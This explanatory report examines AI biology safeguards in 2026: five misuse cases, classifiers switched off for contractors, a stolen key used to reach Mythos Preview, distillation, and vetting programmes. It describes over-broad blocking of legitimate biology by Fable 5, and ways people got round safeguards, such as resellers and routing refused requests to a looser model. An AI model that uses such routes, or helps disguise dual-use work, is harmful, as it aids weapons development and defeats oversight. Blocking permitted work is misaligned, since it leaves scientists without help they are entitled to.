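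A jailbreak that causes no harm can have legal consequences in other ways. California forbids developers to make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, so a company that knew of an unfixed universal jailbreak would have to be careful about claiming that its safeguards were working. The EU's code asks companies to update the safety report they give regulators if they have reason to believe that the report's argument for why the risk is acceptable is no longer valid. A jailbreak that defeated the main biology safeguards could be such a reason.

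Waiting for harm before requiring a report is poorly suited to biological risk, because the first reportable incident could be the attack itself. Anthropic cites the possible lack of early warning signs as one reason it treats biological weapons as a priority. Requiring a report of every jailbreak would be excessive, since FAR.AI's expert-guided testing found hundreds of universal ones for Grok 4.5 alone, though none in biology. A workable rule might cover only universal jailbreaks that get accurate help with biological weapons from models at or above a threshold such as CB-1. Reports could go to the government in confidence, so that regulators learn of a failure without revealing to attackers how to repeat it. California already exempts its incident reports from public-records requests.

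## What has happened in real use?

Almost all the evidence about jailbreaks in biology comes from tests, in which the people asking for dangerous help do not intend to use it. Evidence from real use is scarce because the conversations are private and usually only the developer can study them. Most of the public record of real use comes from two documents that Anthropic published in 2026. *Detecting and countering misuse of AI*, the September threat report, describes five cases in which scientists used Claude in ways that could support the development of biological weapons. The August risk report disclosed that Anthropic's biology classifiers had been switched off for a large group of contractors for eleven months.

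### Five cases from 2026

In May 2026, a classifier blocked a request for help with a grant application. The applicants wanted to do gain-of-function research, which gives an organism new or enhanced properties. Their subject was chikungunya, a mosquito-borne virus that can cause months of severe pain. They appeared to be civilians but planned to do the work at a military research institute. This combination worried Anthropic enough to investigate further, even though the classifier had blocked every related exchange.

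The investigators traced the request to a platform that served dozens of life scientists in countries where Anthropic does not offer its models. Many were virologists with links to civilian or military institutions. Anthropic banned the accounts it had connected to the platform and shared its findings with government authorities and the other AI companies affected. The operator returned within days. Claude later helped edit the chikungunya project's research documents, and Anthropic inferred from them that the work had gone beyond a funding proposal. The classifiers stopped the grant application, but not all of Claude's help with the research.

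Anthropic also discovered in May that a researcher outside the United States had exchanged thousands of messages with Claude over several weeks about an early-stage project on how bird flu adapts to mammals. Such research can help scientists recognise a dangerous natural strain early, but it can also show someone how to create one. The researcher worked at a credible institution, and the group probably had physical access to the virus.

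All of this work used two of Anthropic's weaker models, Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Haiku 4.5. Anthropic describes the help as mainly clerical assistance with analysing data and planning studies, and thinks its stronger models would have helped substantially more. "Clerical" seems to understate the help slightly, because it also included interpreting results and deciding which experiments to do first. In the planning trial described earlier, people using Sonnet 4 scored higher than those with only the internet, but a working virologist knows far more than those participants did and would probably have gained less.

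Anthropic credits its classifiers with keeping the researcher on the weaker models. That is plausible, but Anthropic mentions no blocked attempts on stronger ones, so price or habit may also have contributed.

The classifiers did much less in the other three cases. One involved a reseller's account, through which more than a dozen apparently unconnected customers exchanged tens of thousands of messages with Claude within days. One customer used Claude Opus 5 to write a complete grant application in about an hour. The application was for research on orthopoxviruses, the group that includes smallpox and mpox, at a state-associated laboratory with high-containment facilities. Claude drafted everything, including the central hypothesis, experimental design and statistical plans. This was probably the most substantial scientific help in any of the five cases, and it came from a model that Anthropic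 treats as having CB-1 capabilities.

The classifiers allowed the work because it was dual-use and explicitly concerned weakening a virus. Anthropic was concerned that the same knowledge would be equally useful to someone who wanted to preserve or strengthen the virus. Gounder (2026), in *Anthropic report*, describes the application as a plan to make orthopoxviruses better at evading immune defences, but Anthropic does not say that.

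The last two cases concerned toxins, which do not spread from person to person. In one, a researcher in a state-supported programme used Claude to build a catalogue of toxins from venomous animals, along with software for optimising them. The stated goal was to develop painkillers, antidepressants and other drugs, but some of the toxins were of a type that can cause paralysis. In the other, a researcher used Claude to redesign several toxins for a national research programme and to help write its quarterly progress reports. The researcher told Claude to keep some descriptions in those reports vague.

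Both projects went ahead largely unimpeded, and Anthropic says it designed its classifier to allow this kind of work. The classifier was meant to keep novices from making known weapons that could cause a catastrophe, whereas these users were trained scientists working on new compounds. Anthropic did not estimate how much Claude had advanced either project.

Anthropic banned the accounts in both toxin cases for breaking its rules on where people may use Claude, and did not give biological weapons as the reason. A scientist doing the same work in a permitted country might have kept their account.

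None of the five cases involved Claude Fable or Mythos models. Anthropic has placed much wider restrictions on biology in Fable 5, and these cases do not show how well those restrictions work.

### Getting in without a jailbreak

Anthropic does not describe a universal jailbreak in any of the five cases. Some users obscured the purpose of their research, but much of the evasion involved people hiding their location or identity, or reaching Claude through an intermediary.

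A classifier that applied its rules perfectly would still have let the orthopoxvirus application and the toxin projects through, because the rules allowed them. It also could not have identified the users, except when they revealed who they were, as the chikungunya applicants did by naming a military institute. The contests and leaderboards described earlier mostly measure whether a prompt can get past a safeguard, which was not the main weakness in these cases.

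Banning the users only partly worked. Within weeks, the operator of the chikungunya platform was developing it again under new identities, and its customers could still reach Claude through other companies that offer the model.

Some of the platform's traffic also went through services that did not store conversations, so Anthropic had little to review. ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) explains that the 30-day data retention policy is partly meant to expose dangerous projects spread over many harmless-looking requests. Anthropic says that when attackers used stolen accounts or keys, it caught several of them only by looking across many requests over time. But ai.rud.is suggests that the policy may drive away some customers in heavily regulated industries.

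The chikungunya platform's developers also dealt with refusals by building a system that sent sensitive biology requests to another company's model, which had looser safeguards. Claude wrote much of the software for this system, and a biology classifier would have been unlikely to block that work.

Gounder points out that Anthropic did not name the other model or say whether it answered. If it did answer, the researchers still got help, and Claude's refusals made a difference only to the extent that the other model was weaker. If the platform was running an open-weight model on its own computers, no developer could have seen the requests.

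Other AI companies have published reports of misuse for purposes such as surveillance, but none appears to have described comparable biology cases. Anthropic says it knows of no private company of any kind that had previously published evidence that people might be misusing its platform to develop biological weapons. The lack of such reports from OpenAI, Google, xAI and Meta is weak evidence that their models have not been used this way. Anthropic shared its findings with the other affected companies, so at least one of them has probably been able to look for the same users.

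Tom Inglesby, who directs the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, gave Anthropic credit for catching the attempts and disclosing them. But in a LinkedIn post that Gounder quotes, he wrote that these efforts were voluntary and that no US government policy requires developers to assess frontier models for biological risks to national security. He told Bettelheim and Owens that the public needs to know that someone is reviewing the most powerful models for such risks.

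### Were these weapons programmes?

Anthropic says the people involved are working scientists and does not claim that they intended harm. It withheld the names of the institutions and countries, partly because identifying the scientists could put them in danger. In the New York Times report *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons*, Volz quotes Jacob Klein, Anthropic's head of threat intelligence, on the chikungunya case: "What we don't know is if the research was meant to be weaponised." Klein still found it concerning that a military institution was doing gain-of-function research.

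Two former US officials who reviewed the threat report before its release described the cases in more alarming terms than Anthropic, which does not say that any of the scientists was developing a weapon. Andrew Weber, an assistant secretary of defence in the Obama administration, called them "chilling examples of state-sponsored biological weapons developers" using leading AI models. Susan Monarez, a microbiologist who briefly led the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, told Volz that the cases were real-world evidence of bad actors covertly trying to use advanced AI to build pathogens.

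Gregory Koblentz, a biodefence scholar at George Mason University, was more cautious. He told Gounder that the pathogens in the cases currently threaten public health in parts of the world, so studying them is not suspicious in itself. This argument applies better to the virus projects than to the work on toxins. He said a military connection doesn't prove much either, because the US military also pays for research on diseases that could affect its troops. Koblentz would decide whether a project belonged to a weapons programme by looking at the scientist's publications, the institution's affiliations, the funding, and other evidence that the country had such a programme. Anthropic has published very little of this information, so readers cannot judge for themselves.

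The scientists' efforts to disguise their access are also weak evidence of bad intent. Koblentz said that secrecy can be a sign of a weapons programme, but that scientists may just want the best tools for their research and careers. Suppose 1,000 scientists in a country that Anthropic does not serve are using Claude, and ten of them are working on weapons. All 1,000 had to get around the block, so the chance that any one of them is working on weapons is still 1%. Secrecy that was not needed to get around the block, such as the request for vague descriptions of toxins, is stronger evidence, though ordinary confidentiality could explain that too.

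A scientist's good faith would not settle the question either. Anthropic gives the example of Biopreparat, the Soviet biological weapons programme, which employed thousands of researchers, most of whom believed they were doing basic or defensive research. The warning is fair, but it applies to almost any state laboratory. Identifying the dangerous ones would take the kind of outside evidence that Koblentz describes.

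It is also hard to tell how typical the five cases are, because Anthropic chose them for being notable and new. In a separate search of 30 days of activity linked to what it calls "adversarial state institutions", Anthropic found about 35 research efforts. Most were ordinary civilian science, and Anthropic did not say how many of the others had notable dual-use potential. The search also covered only institutions. All five cases appear to involve trained scientists, so they provide no evidence about the novices the classifiers were mainly built to stop.

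Outsiders cannot check Anthropic's account without seeing the conversations, and the company has an interest in how people read it. Anthropic concludes that developers need to verify users, keep data and offer advanced biology through trusted access. That may well be right, and Weber also wants to limit such tools to trusted researchers, but the evidence comes from Anthropic, which was already doing or planning all three.

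Some of the coverage also made the safeguards sound more effective than they were. The New York Times headline said Anthropic had "blocked" possible efforts to build weapons, and Gounder wrote that the company had blocked "five concerning chats". The classifiers fully blocked a set of requests in only one of the cases, and in three they let most of the work proceed. Anthropic banned the accounts only after Claude had given the help.

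### Eleven months without classifiers

Because of the failure described earlier, users of Anthropic's own contractor platforms did not need to evade its biology classifiers. The Next Web reports that the roughly 50,000 people with access produced around 133 million exchanges without the classifiers between May 2025 and April 2026. The vast majority of these people could hold open-ended conversations with the models as well as rate set answers.

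Anthropic acknowledges that someone planning an attack could probably have got a job with one of the outside vendors before April 2026, because the vendors' vetting was so weak.

Because the same setting had turned off logging, Anthropic had Claude Sonnet 5 search every message people had sent during the period for harmful biology. It flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk.

| Who produced the transcript | Flagged as high risk | Read by staff in the review |
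|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's own teams, using the same systems | 757 | None reported |
| People doing planned red teaming | 378 | 30, chosen at random |
| Everyone else | 62 | 62 |

Staff found no clearly concerning misuse, though a few conversations were potentially dual-use. Anthropic considers it very unlikely that the gap increased the risk of an attack. One reason is that most conversations were short, while a weapons project would probably need help over many weeks.

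The red-teaming transcripts are the weakest part of this review. A person with bad intentions could have taken a red-teaming job, and their dangerous questions would have looked like ordinary work. By the same 95% standard used for FAR.AI's results, finding no misuse in 30 random transcripts is compatible with misuse in up to about 35 of the 378. Reading the rest would have narrowed that range, but only if staff could tell a malicious question from one that a red teamer had been asked to try.

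The review was probably also less sensitive than the missing classifiers would have been. The latest version of Anthropic's classifiers blocks about 0.05% of traffic in ordinary use. At that rate, they would have blocked about 66,500 of the 133 million exchanges, nearly all of them harmless. Sonnet 5 flagged only 1,197 transcripts, though the two figures are not directly comparable because one transcript can contain many exchanges. A narrow definition of high risk makes sense when people have to read the flagged transcripts, but it makes subtle cases easier to miss.

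Novices would need a great deal of help, so it is reassuring that the conversations were short. But, as thezvi argues, a single conversation could be enough for someone with more skill.

Anthropic is still probably right that the gap did no harm, mainly because so few people want to make a biological weapon. If one person in a million did, a random group of 50,000 people would have about a 5% chance of including one. Someone with that aim might have sought a contractor job, but they would have had little reason to unless they knew the classifiers were off. Nothing published suggests that anyone outside the company knew.

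Anthropic says it disclosed the failure partly to encourage other developers to check for similar gaps. According to The Next Web, no rivals have published anything comparable about their safeguards. Like Anthropic, most large developers need people to rate their models' answers, so the same mistake could easily have happened elsewhere.

### Stolen access to Mythos Preview

In April 2026, an outside tip alerted Anthropic to another problem involving the firms that supply its contractors. A few contractors had exploited a flaw in a data-collection system to get an API key, a credential that lets software use a model, and then used models that were not part of their assigned work.

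The access lasted several weeks. For about two of those weeks, it included Claude Mythos Preview, one of Anthropic's most capable models, with no blocking biology classifiers. The Next Web reports that Anthropic contained the problem within 90 minutes of learning about it, and that nobody obtained model weights or customer data. However, Anthropic's own monitoring had not detected the theft during those weeks.

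Anthropic reviewed the logs and considers the risk low. thezvi agrees that the contractors are unlikely to have been working on biological weapons. He would worry much more that they used the access for distillation (training one model on the answers of a stronger one). There is no public evidence that they did this.

Distillation could still matter a great deal for biology, because the new model can gain some of the stronger model's abilities without its safeguards. Anthropic says these can include dangerous biological abilities, even when the copied answers contain little biology. It attributes more than 151 million exchanges between May and July 2026 to a distillation campaign by Alibaba alone. In Anthropic's tests, its defences clearly reduced what the new model gained in coding and cybersecurity, but ai.rud.is reports that the results for biology were mixed. Anthropic describes these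 defences as "not yet highly robust" against deliberate attempts to get around them.

The August report also considers whether someone could hijack an AI agent that belongs to a customer exempt from the classifiers. Anthropic thinks it extremely unlikely that an attacker could get meaningful help with a weapon this way. According to ai.rud.is, part of the argument is that if hijacking these agents worked well, criminals would already be doing it on a large scale to get free use of the models, and apparently nobody has managed to. That is reasonable evidence against a large, reliable operation, but weaker evidence about an attacker who needs only one agent for a short time and has good reason to keep quiet.

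### From "very low" to "low"

In February 2026, Anthropic rated the risk that its models would contribute to an attack with known chemical or biological weapons as "very low". In August it revised the February rating to "low" because that rating had assumed that classifiers were protecting the models, and for about 50,000 people they were not. Anthropic had not found any misuse. Most press coverage concerned a different change in the same report, which raised the risk rating for misaligned models (those that act against their developers' intentions) from "very low" to "low".

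Neither term has a strict definition, as thezvi notes, so it is hard to tell how large the revision was. The August report does give some rough probabilities for novel weapons, a separate category that Anthropic continued to rate "low", with substantial uncertainty. For each group or state that might develop such a weapon, thezvi reports these estimates:

- a 1% to 10% chance that it makes an attempt
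- a 1% to 10% chance that an attempt produces something much worse than COVID-19
- a 5% to 20% chance per decade that a finished weapon is used, deliberately or by accident

Multiplying the lowest figures gives a chance of 1 in 200,000, and multiplying the highest gives 1 in 500. Ten such groups at the high end would bring the total to about 1 in 50 per decade, which Anthropic treats as a high estimate. "Low" can therefore include a 2% chance per decade of a disaster worse than the COVID-19 pandemic.

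thezvi thinks that even the high estimate may be too low. States have tried to build biological weapons more often than these figures suggest, a group that fails can try again, and the chance of success depends on how much help AI gives. The five cases bear on the first of Anthropic's three estimates, the chance of an attempt. If even one of those projects belonged to a weapons programme, then for that state the chance of an attempt is already 100%, and the remaining protection would have to come from the difficulty of the work and from whatever help the models refused to give.

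## What do the safeguards cost legitimate scientists?

Safeguards that stop a model from helping a weapons programme can also stop it from helping scientists who do similar work for good reasons. The clearest example is Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic released in June 2026 with almost all biology queries blocked. When a classifier recognised a question as biology, the system passed it to a weaker Opus model, even if the question came from a student revising for an exam.

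Anthropic knew this would frustrate people. It had concluded that Fable 5 could significantly help someone develop a biological weapon, and it did not yet have a classifier precise enough to avoid blocking harmless questions. Waiting for one would have delayed the model by weeks or months for everyone, including people who never ask about biology. Anthropic chose the earlier release, which mostly affected people with biology questions.

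Vetted access did not help most of these scientists either. In June, Anthropic launched Mythos 5, the same underlying model with some safeguards lifted, for a small group of cyberdefenders and infrastructure providers. Anthropic promised that a broader programme would follow.

### The boundary and its safety margin

Anthropic places biology requests on a spectrum from clearly benign, through dual-use, to clearly harmful. The classifier blocks the harmful and dual-use requests, plus a safety margin of requests that are very likely harmless. At launch, that margin included most of ordinary biology.

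Developers need a margin because the classifier misjudges some requests. Suppose every request has a true risk between 0 and 100, the developer wants to block everything at 70 or above, and the classifier's estimate can be off by up to 20 points in either direction. A request with a true risk of 70 might score only 50, so the developer has to block everything that scores 50 or more. This can also block requests with a true risk as low as 30. If a better classifier is never off by more than 5 points, the developer can raise the boundary to 65 and still block everything at 70 or above, without blocking any request with a true risk below 60.

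Moving the boundary from 50 to 65 without improving the classifier would also let some dangerous requests through. Users could not easily tell this change from an improvement to the classifier, because either way they would notice only that the model answered more of their questions.

Anthropic says its August update improved the classifier. Experts inside and outside the company commented on the rewritten rules, which describe benign uses in detail. After the update, Fable 5 answered many more questions about symptoms, lab results and biology coursework, and gave healthcare professionals more help with clinical tasks. Biology-related fallbacks fell by about 85% in the company's tests. Virology, toxicology and molecular design remained blocked, and Anthropic acknowledged that Fable 5 was still not usable for professional biology research or drug development.

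### What the 85% leaves out

The figure measures how much less often Fable 5 falls back, not how many harmful requests now get through. Suppose the old classifier blocked 1,000 requests, ten of them harmful, and the new one blocks 150. Those 150 might include all ten harmful requests or none, and the reduction would be 85% either way. To show the difference, Anthropic would have to publish each classifier's miss rate on the same set of harmful requests. It says only that it checked the new one would "still generally trigger" on harmful and dual-use research content.

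Anthropic has also described the figure in two ways. In August it called the 85% a fall in biology-related fallbacks. *Made with Fable 5.1*, its September announcement of the next model, applies the 85% to benign requests about elementary biology and medicine. Both descriptions could be roughly right if such requests had caused nearly all the fallbacks, which is plausible, since far more people ask about their symptoms than about viral genetics. But the second description gives virologists no reason to expect any improvement.

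Anthropic may not count a virologist's blocked questions as mistakes. It uses "false positive" for requests outside the categories it means to block, and those categories include dual-use research. When the system passes a vaccine developer's question to Opus, the classifier is working as designed. Fable 5 could therefore have a false positive rate of zero and still answer no professional virology questions, so published false positive rates leave out much of the legitimate research that the safeguards hinder.

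### What researchers complained about

Researchers objected as soon as Fable 5 came out. According to pharmaphorum's *Anthropic puts life sciences at heart of new AI model*, they were furious that users would sometimes be switched to a weaker model without knowing it. Behnam Neyshabur, a former principal scientist at Anthropic, mocked the restrictions on social media: "Working on AI for cancer? Sorry, I can't help you."

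Anthropic replied that Fable 5 had handled 95% of cases in its tests without rerouting them, and that it was working to reduce false positives as quickly as it could. It also dropped the plan for invisible switches and said it would alert users. The alerts were an improvement, but the 95% figure offers biologists little reassurance because it is an average over every subject.

Scientists need to know when they have been switched to another model, or they may attribute results to the wrong one. Even a visible switch makes work harder to reproduce, because the same question may go to one model before a classifier update and another afterwards. IntuitionLabs' *Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1* (2026), a vendor's guide, advises researchers to record the exact model, the time and any fallbacks.

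### How much a weaker model matters

No study appears to have measured how much research these restrictions have delayed or prevented. Benchmarks give a rough idea of what a scientist loses when a weaker model answers.

When Fable 5's safeguards blocked a biology question, Opus 5 answered it instead. On Terminal-Bench-Science, a test of scientific research tasks, Fable 5 scored 24.7% and Opus 5 scored 29.0% in Anthropic's September comparison. The difference is within the margin of error, so the test showed no measurable loss from this fallback. The new Fable 5.1 scored 52.6%, but its blocked biology questions also went to Opus 5, which scored almost 24 points lower. In November, Anthropic reported 74.6% for Fable 5.2 and 58.7% for the newer Opus 5.5, a gap of about 16 points. The performance scientists lose in a fallback can therefore change a good deal with each release, even if the classifier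 stays the same. The test is not specific to biology, so these gaps are only a guide.

An overall score can also hide how much the safeguards hinder particular scientists. Mythos 5.2, which is Fable 5.2 with looser safeguards, scored 75.3% on the same test, only 0.7 points more than Fable 5.2. Anthropic attributes the difference to tasks where the safeguards intervened. The safeguards apparently had little effect on the overall score, but they could hinder a toxicologist much more, since such tasks might make up most of the job.

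For protein design, whether the safeguards allow the work may matter more than which model a scientist uses. Mythos 5.2 scored 85.1% on designing proteins that bind to a chosen target, an early step in developing many drugs. Opus 5.5 scored 82.6% with its safeguards off. A scientist limited to Opus would lose little if its safeguards allowed the work, but Opus has biology restrictions too.

The potential benefit to drug research seems large. Nearly half of the binders designed by Mythos 5.1 worked when outside laboratories tested them, compared with the 10% to 15% that Anthropic gives as typical for the field. However, Anthropic was reporting on its own product, and a working binder still needs much more development before it could become a medicine.

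### The exemptions Anthropic disclosed in February

Before Fable 5, Anthropic had already exempted some users from its biology classifiers after vetting them manually, according to its February 2026 risk report. One life sciences company reportedly had exemptions for up to 10,000 users.

If that figure is right, Anthropic probably relied on the employer to decide which individuals should have access, since it could hardly have investigated each of them. Under the earlier assumption that one person in a million wants to make a biological weapon, a random group of 10,000 would have about a 1% chance of including such a person, compared with 5% for the 50,000 contractors. But a life sciences company's staff would include many more people with the training to use the model's answers.

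An exemption also removes the classifiers' protection where a looser classifier might have been enough. Anthropic said in the same report that it expected to develop its access controls for exemptions further.

### Anthropic's verification programme

Anthropic's newer approach is the Life Sciences Verification Program, which it developed with the US government. It gives vetted professionals access to Mythos, Opus and Sonnet models with biology safeguards designed for research and development. All other safeguards stay in place, so a biologist in the programme does not get looser cybersecurity restrictions.

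The programme started small. Anthropic had enrolled its first participants by late August, and IntuitionLabs described the programme as invitation-only in early September, when Mythos 5.1 was available only to a set of US organisations. By November, life scientists could apply for access to Mythos 5.2. Anthropic keeps Mythos users' data for 30 days by default to monitor for misuse.

Anthropic has said less in public about what it checks. Its *Usage Policy* refers to "program-specific eligibility criteria", and its announcements of the programme describe the intended users only as life science professionals and vetted organisations. A laboratory cannot tell from these documents how likely it is to be admitted.

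### OpenAI's two tiers

OpenAI has built its programme around GPT-Rosalind, a family of models for life sciences research. According to *Introducing GPT‑Rosalind for life sciences research* (2026), OpenAI limits access to organisations that do legitimate research with a clear public benefit, have proper governance and controls against misuse, and restrict the model to approved users in a secure, well-managed environment.

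By late 2026 there were two tiers, which OpenAI's *GPT-Rosalind for life sciences research* describes in detail.

| | Rosalind Discovery | Rosalind Research |
|---|---|---|
| Intended work | Everyday science, such as analysing data, interpreting protocols and planning experiments | Frontier biology |
| Models | Rosalind 5.5 | GPT-5.5 Rosalind Research and, for a limited set of organisations, GPT-6 Rosalind Research |
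| Safeguards | Specific to this tier, with stricter monitoring | Specific to this tier, with less strict monitoring |
| Approval | Review of the organisation | Additional review, even for organisations already in Discovery |

An authorised representative must verify the organisation and describe the research and the intended use. A verified owner or administrator then accepts the terms, and the organisation chooses which approved staff can use the model. OpenAI does not extend one laboratory's approval to the rest of its university. Users may not share their credentials or offer the model to outsiders through their own products.

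OpenAI also has a special access programme for selected institutions, and its description of the programme acknowledges that its standard safeguards "can create high friction for some researchers". OpenAI considers an institution's biosafety and security controls as well as the proposed use. Institutions it admits can get more detailed answers in dual-use areas, but the models still block some requests.

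Scientists outside OpenAI's programme probably lost only a modest amount at first. In April, GPT-Rosalind beat the general-purpose GPT-5.4 on six of 11 kinds of research task in one benchmark, so they would have lost little or nothing on the other five. OpenAI has since released stronger versions of both models, so the difference may have changed.

### Is vetting the only safe way?

Anthropic presents trusted access as the way to give professional biologists its strongest models. The best argument for this is that vetting can sometimes tell a vaccine developer from an attacker who sends the same prompt, which no classifier can do.

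Suppose 100,000 legitimate scientists and one attacker want advanced help with virology. If vetting admits 80% of the scientists and has a 10% chance of admitting the attacker, 80,000 scientists get help, and the attacker's chance of getting it is 90% lower than it would be without vetting. These numbers are invented, and the 10% is the hardest to achieve because a serious attacker will prepare for the checks.

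This is a good argument for vetting, but it does not show that all advanced biology requires vetting. Until August, Anthropic was also blocking most questions about health and coursework, and it unblocked many of them by writing better rules. Much of molecular design has little to do with weapons, so more precise rules might allow some of that work too. OpenAI's safe completion can also give unvetted users part of what they need. Vetting seems most necessary for detailed, sustained help with dangerous pathogens and toxins, where a partial answer is of little use to a professional and a full one could do great harm.

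### Small and foreign laboratories

Trusted access has so far favoured American organisations. OpenAI limited GPT-Rosalind to US enterprises for almost five months, until 11 September 2026. OpenAI now accepts eligible organisations worldwide, but its academic plan is open only to laboratories at US universities. University laboratories elsewhere have to apply under a business or enterprise agreement. HLTH (2026) reports that, after the June export controls, Anthropic restored access to Mythos 5 only for approved US organisations. Anthropic says it is working with the government to admit international partners.

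Delays this long can defeat their own purpose. Open-weight models trail proprietary ones by only a few months on general tests, so a foreign laboratory that waits five months for access may by then be able to download a model about as capable as the one it asked for and use it with no monitoring. Other scientists may reach the proprietary model through a reseller, as some did in the cases that Anthropic investigated. Each legitimate scientist who does this makes the dangerous users of resellers harder to notice.

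A laboratory's size also matters. A drug company already has administrators, secure computer systems and a compliance department, but a laboratory of three people may have none of these, however careful its work. Anthropic offers scientists discounted plans and up to $50,000 in credits per project, but in August biologists and chemists on those plans could still use only its Opus-class models.

These restrictions could hurt public health if the laboratories closest to an outbreak are among the last to get access. Letting a university's biosafety office or a national health agency vouch for small laboratories would help, though the developer would then depend on how well those institutions check them.

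### Stolen accounts and insiders

A trusted account is more useful to a thief than an ordinary one, and the risk is real, since contractors used a stolen key to reach Mythos Preview. OpenAI bans users from sharing credentials and can remove those who do, but the ban cannot stop someone from handing over a password. Limiting access to named people in one approved workspace protects accounts better, because activity from anywhere else stands out.

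Monitoring matters more once a developer has relaxed its classifiers, but it conflicts with scientists' need for confidentiality. A company may not want its unpublished drug designs on a developer's servers for 30 days. Anthropic's answer is Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, a system that runs automated monitoring on data stored in the customer's own cloud. By default, the customer also does any human review. That should work reasonably well against one dishonest employee, but it is much weaker if the organisation itself is the problem, because the reviewers would work for that organisation.

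Vetting is also weak against misuse by scientists with genuine research jobs. The bird flu researcher in Anthropic's threat report might well have passed a check for legitimate research. Vetting would still have given Anthropic the researcher's name, employer and stated purpose at the start, so investigators could have compared that purpose with the conversations. This makes misuse easier to detect, but may not prevent it.

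For this reason, passing a check should not give a scientist access to everything. Someone approved to design cancer drugs has no obvious need for help with growing a virus. OpenAI's separate tiers partly match access to need. Narrower permissions for individual projects would match it more closely, but would also mean more paperwork for scientists.

### Should companies decide who may do research?

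*United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research*, issued in July 2026, defines the areas of research that the government considers most dangerous to national security and prohibits federal funding for them. Anthropic's restrictions on Fable 5 cover far more, including all of virology and toxicology. Most of the research they cover is legal, and governments fund a lot of it.

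Biologists can still do an experiment that a company declines to help with, as they did before these models existed until very recently. But if the models speed up research as much as their developers say, access to them will affect which laboratories make discoveries first. Companies are making these decisions about access partly because, as Gounder points out, there are no legal guardrails against this kind of misuse.

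Anthropic also has a commercial interest in the field. According to its *Early progress on accelerating drug development with Claude* (2026), the company has research partnerships with six organisations, including the drug company Bristol Myers Squibb, and has begun its own drug discovery programmes for rare childhood forms of muscular dystrophy. Some laboratories that apply for access may therefore compete with Anthropic or its partners. Nothing published suggests that Anthropic has treated competitors unfairly, but a rejected applicant would struggle to find out if it had.

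The US government's role in Anthropic's programme adds some public authority, though that may not reassure a foreign laboratory. OpenAI tells applicants with questions about a decision to follow the instructions in their notice and then, if necessary, contact its support staff. Being able to appeal to someone outside the company would protect applicants better, as would regular figures on how many laboratories apply, how many are accepted and how long they wait, broken down by country and laboratory size.
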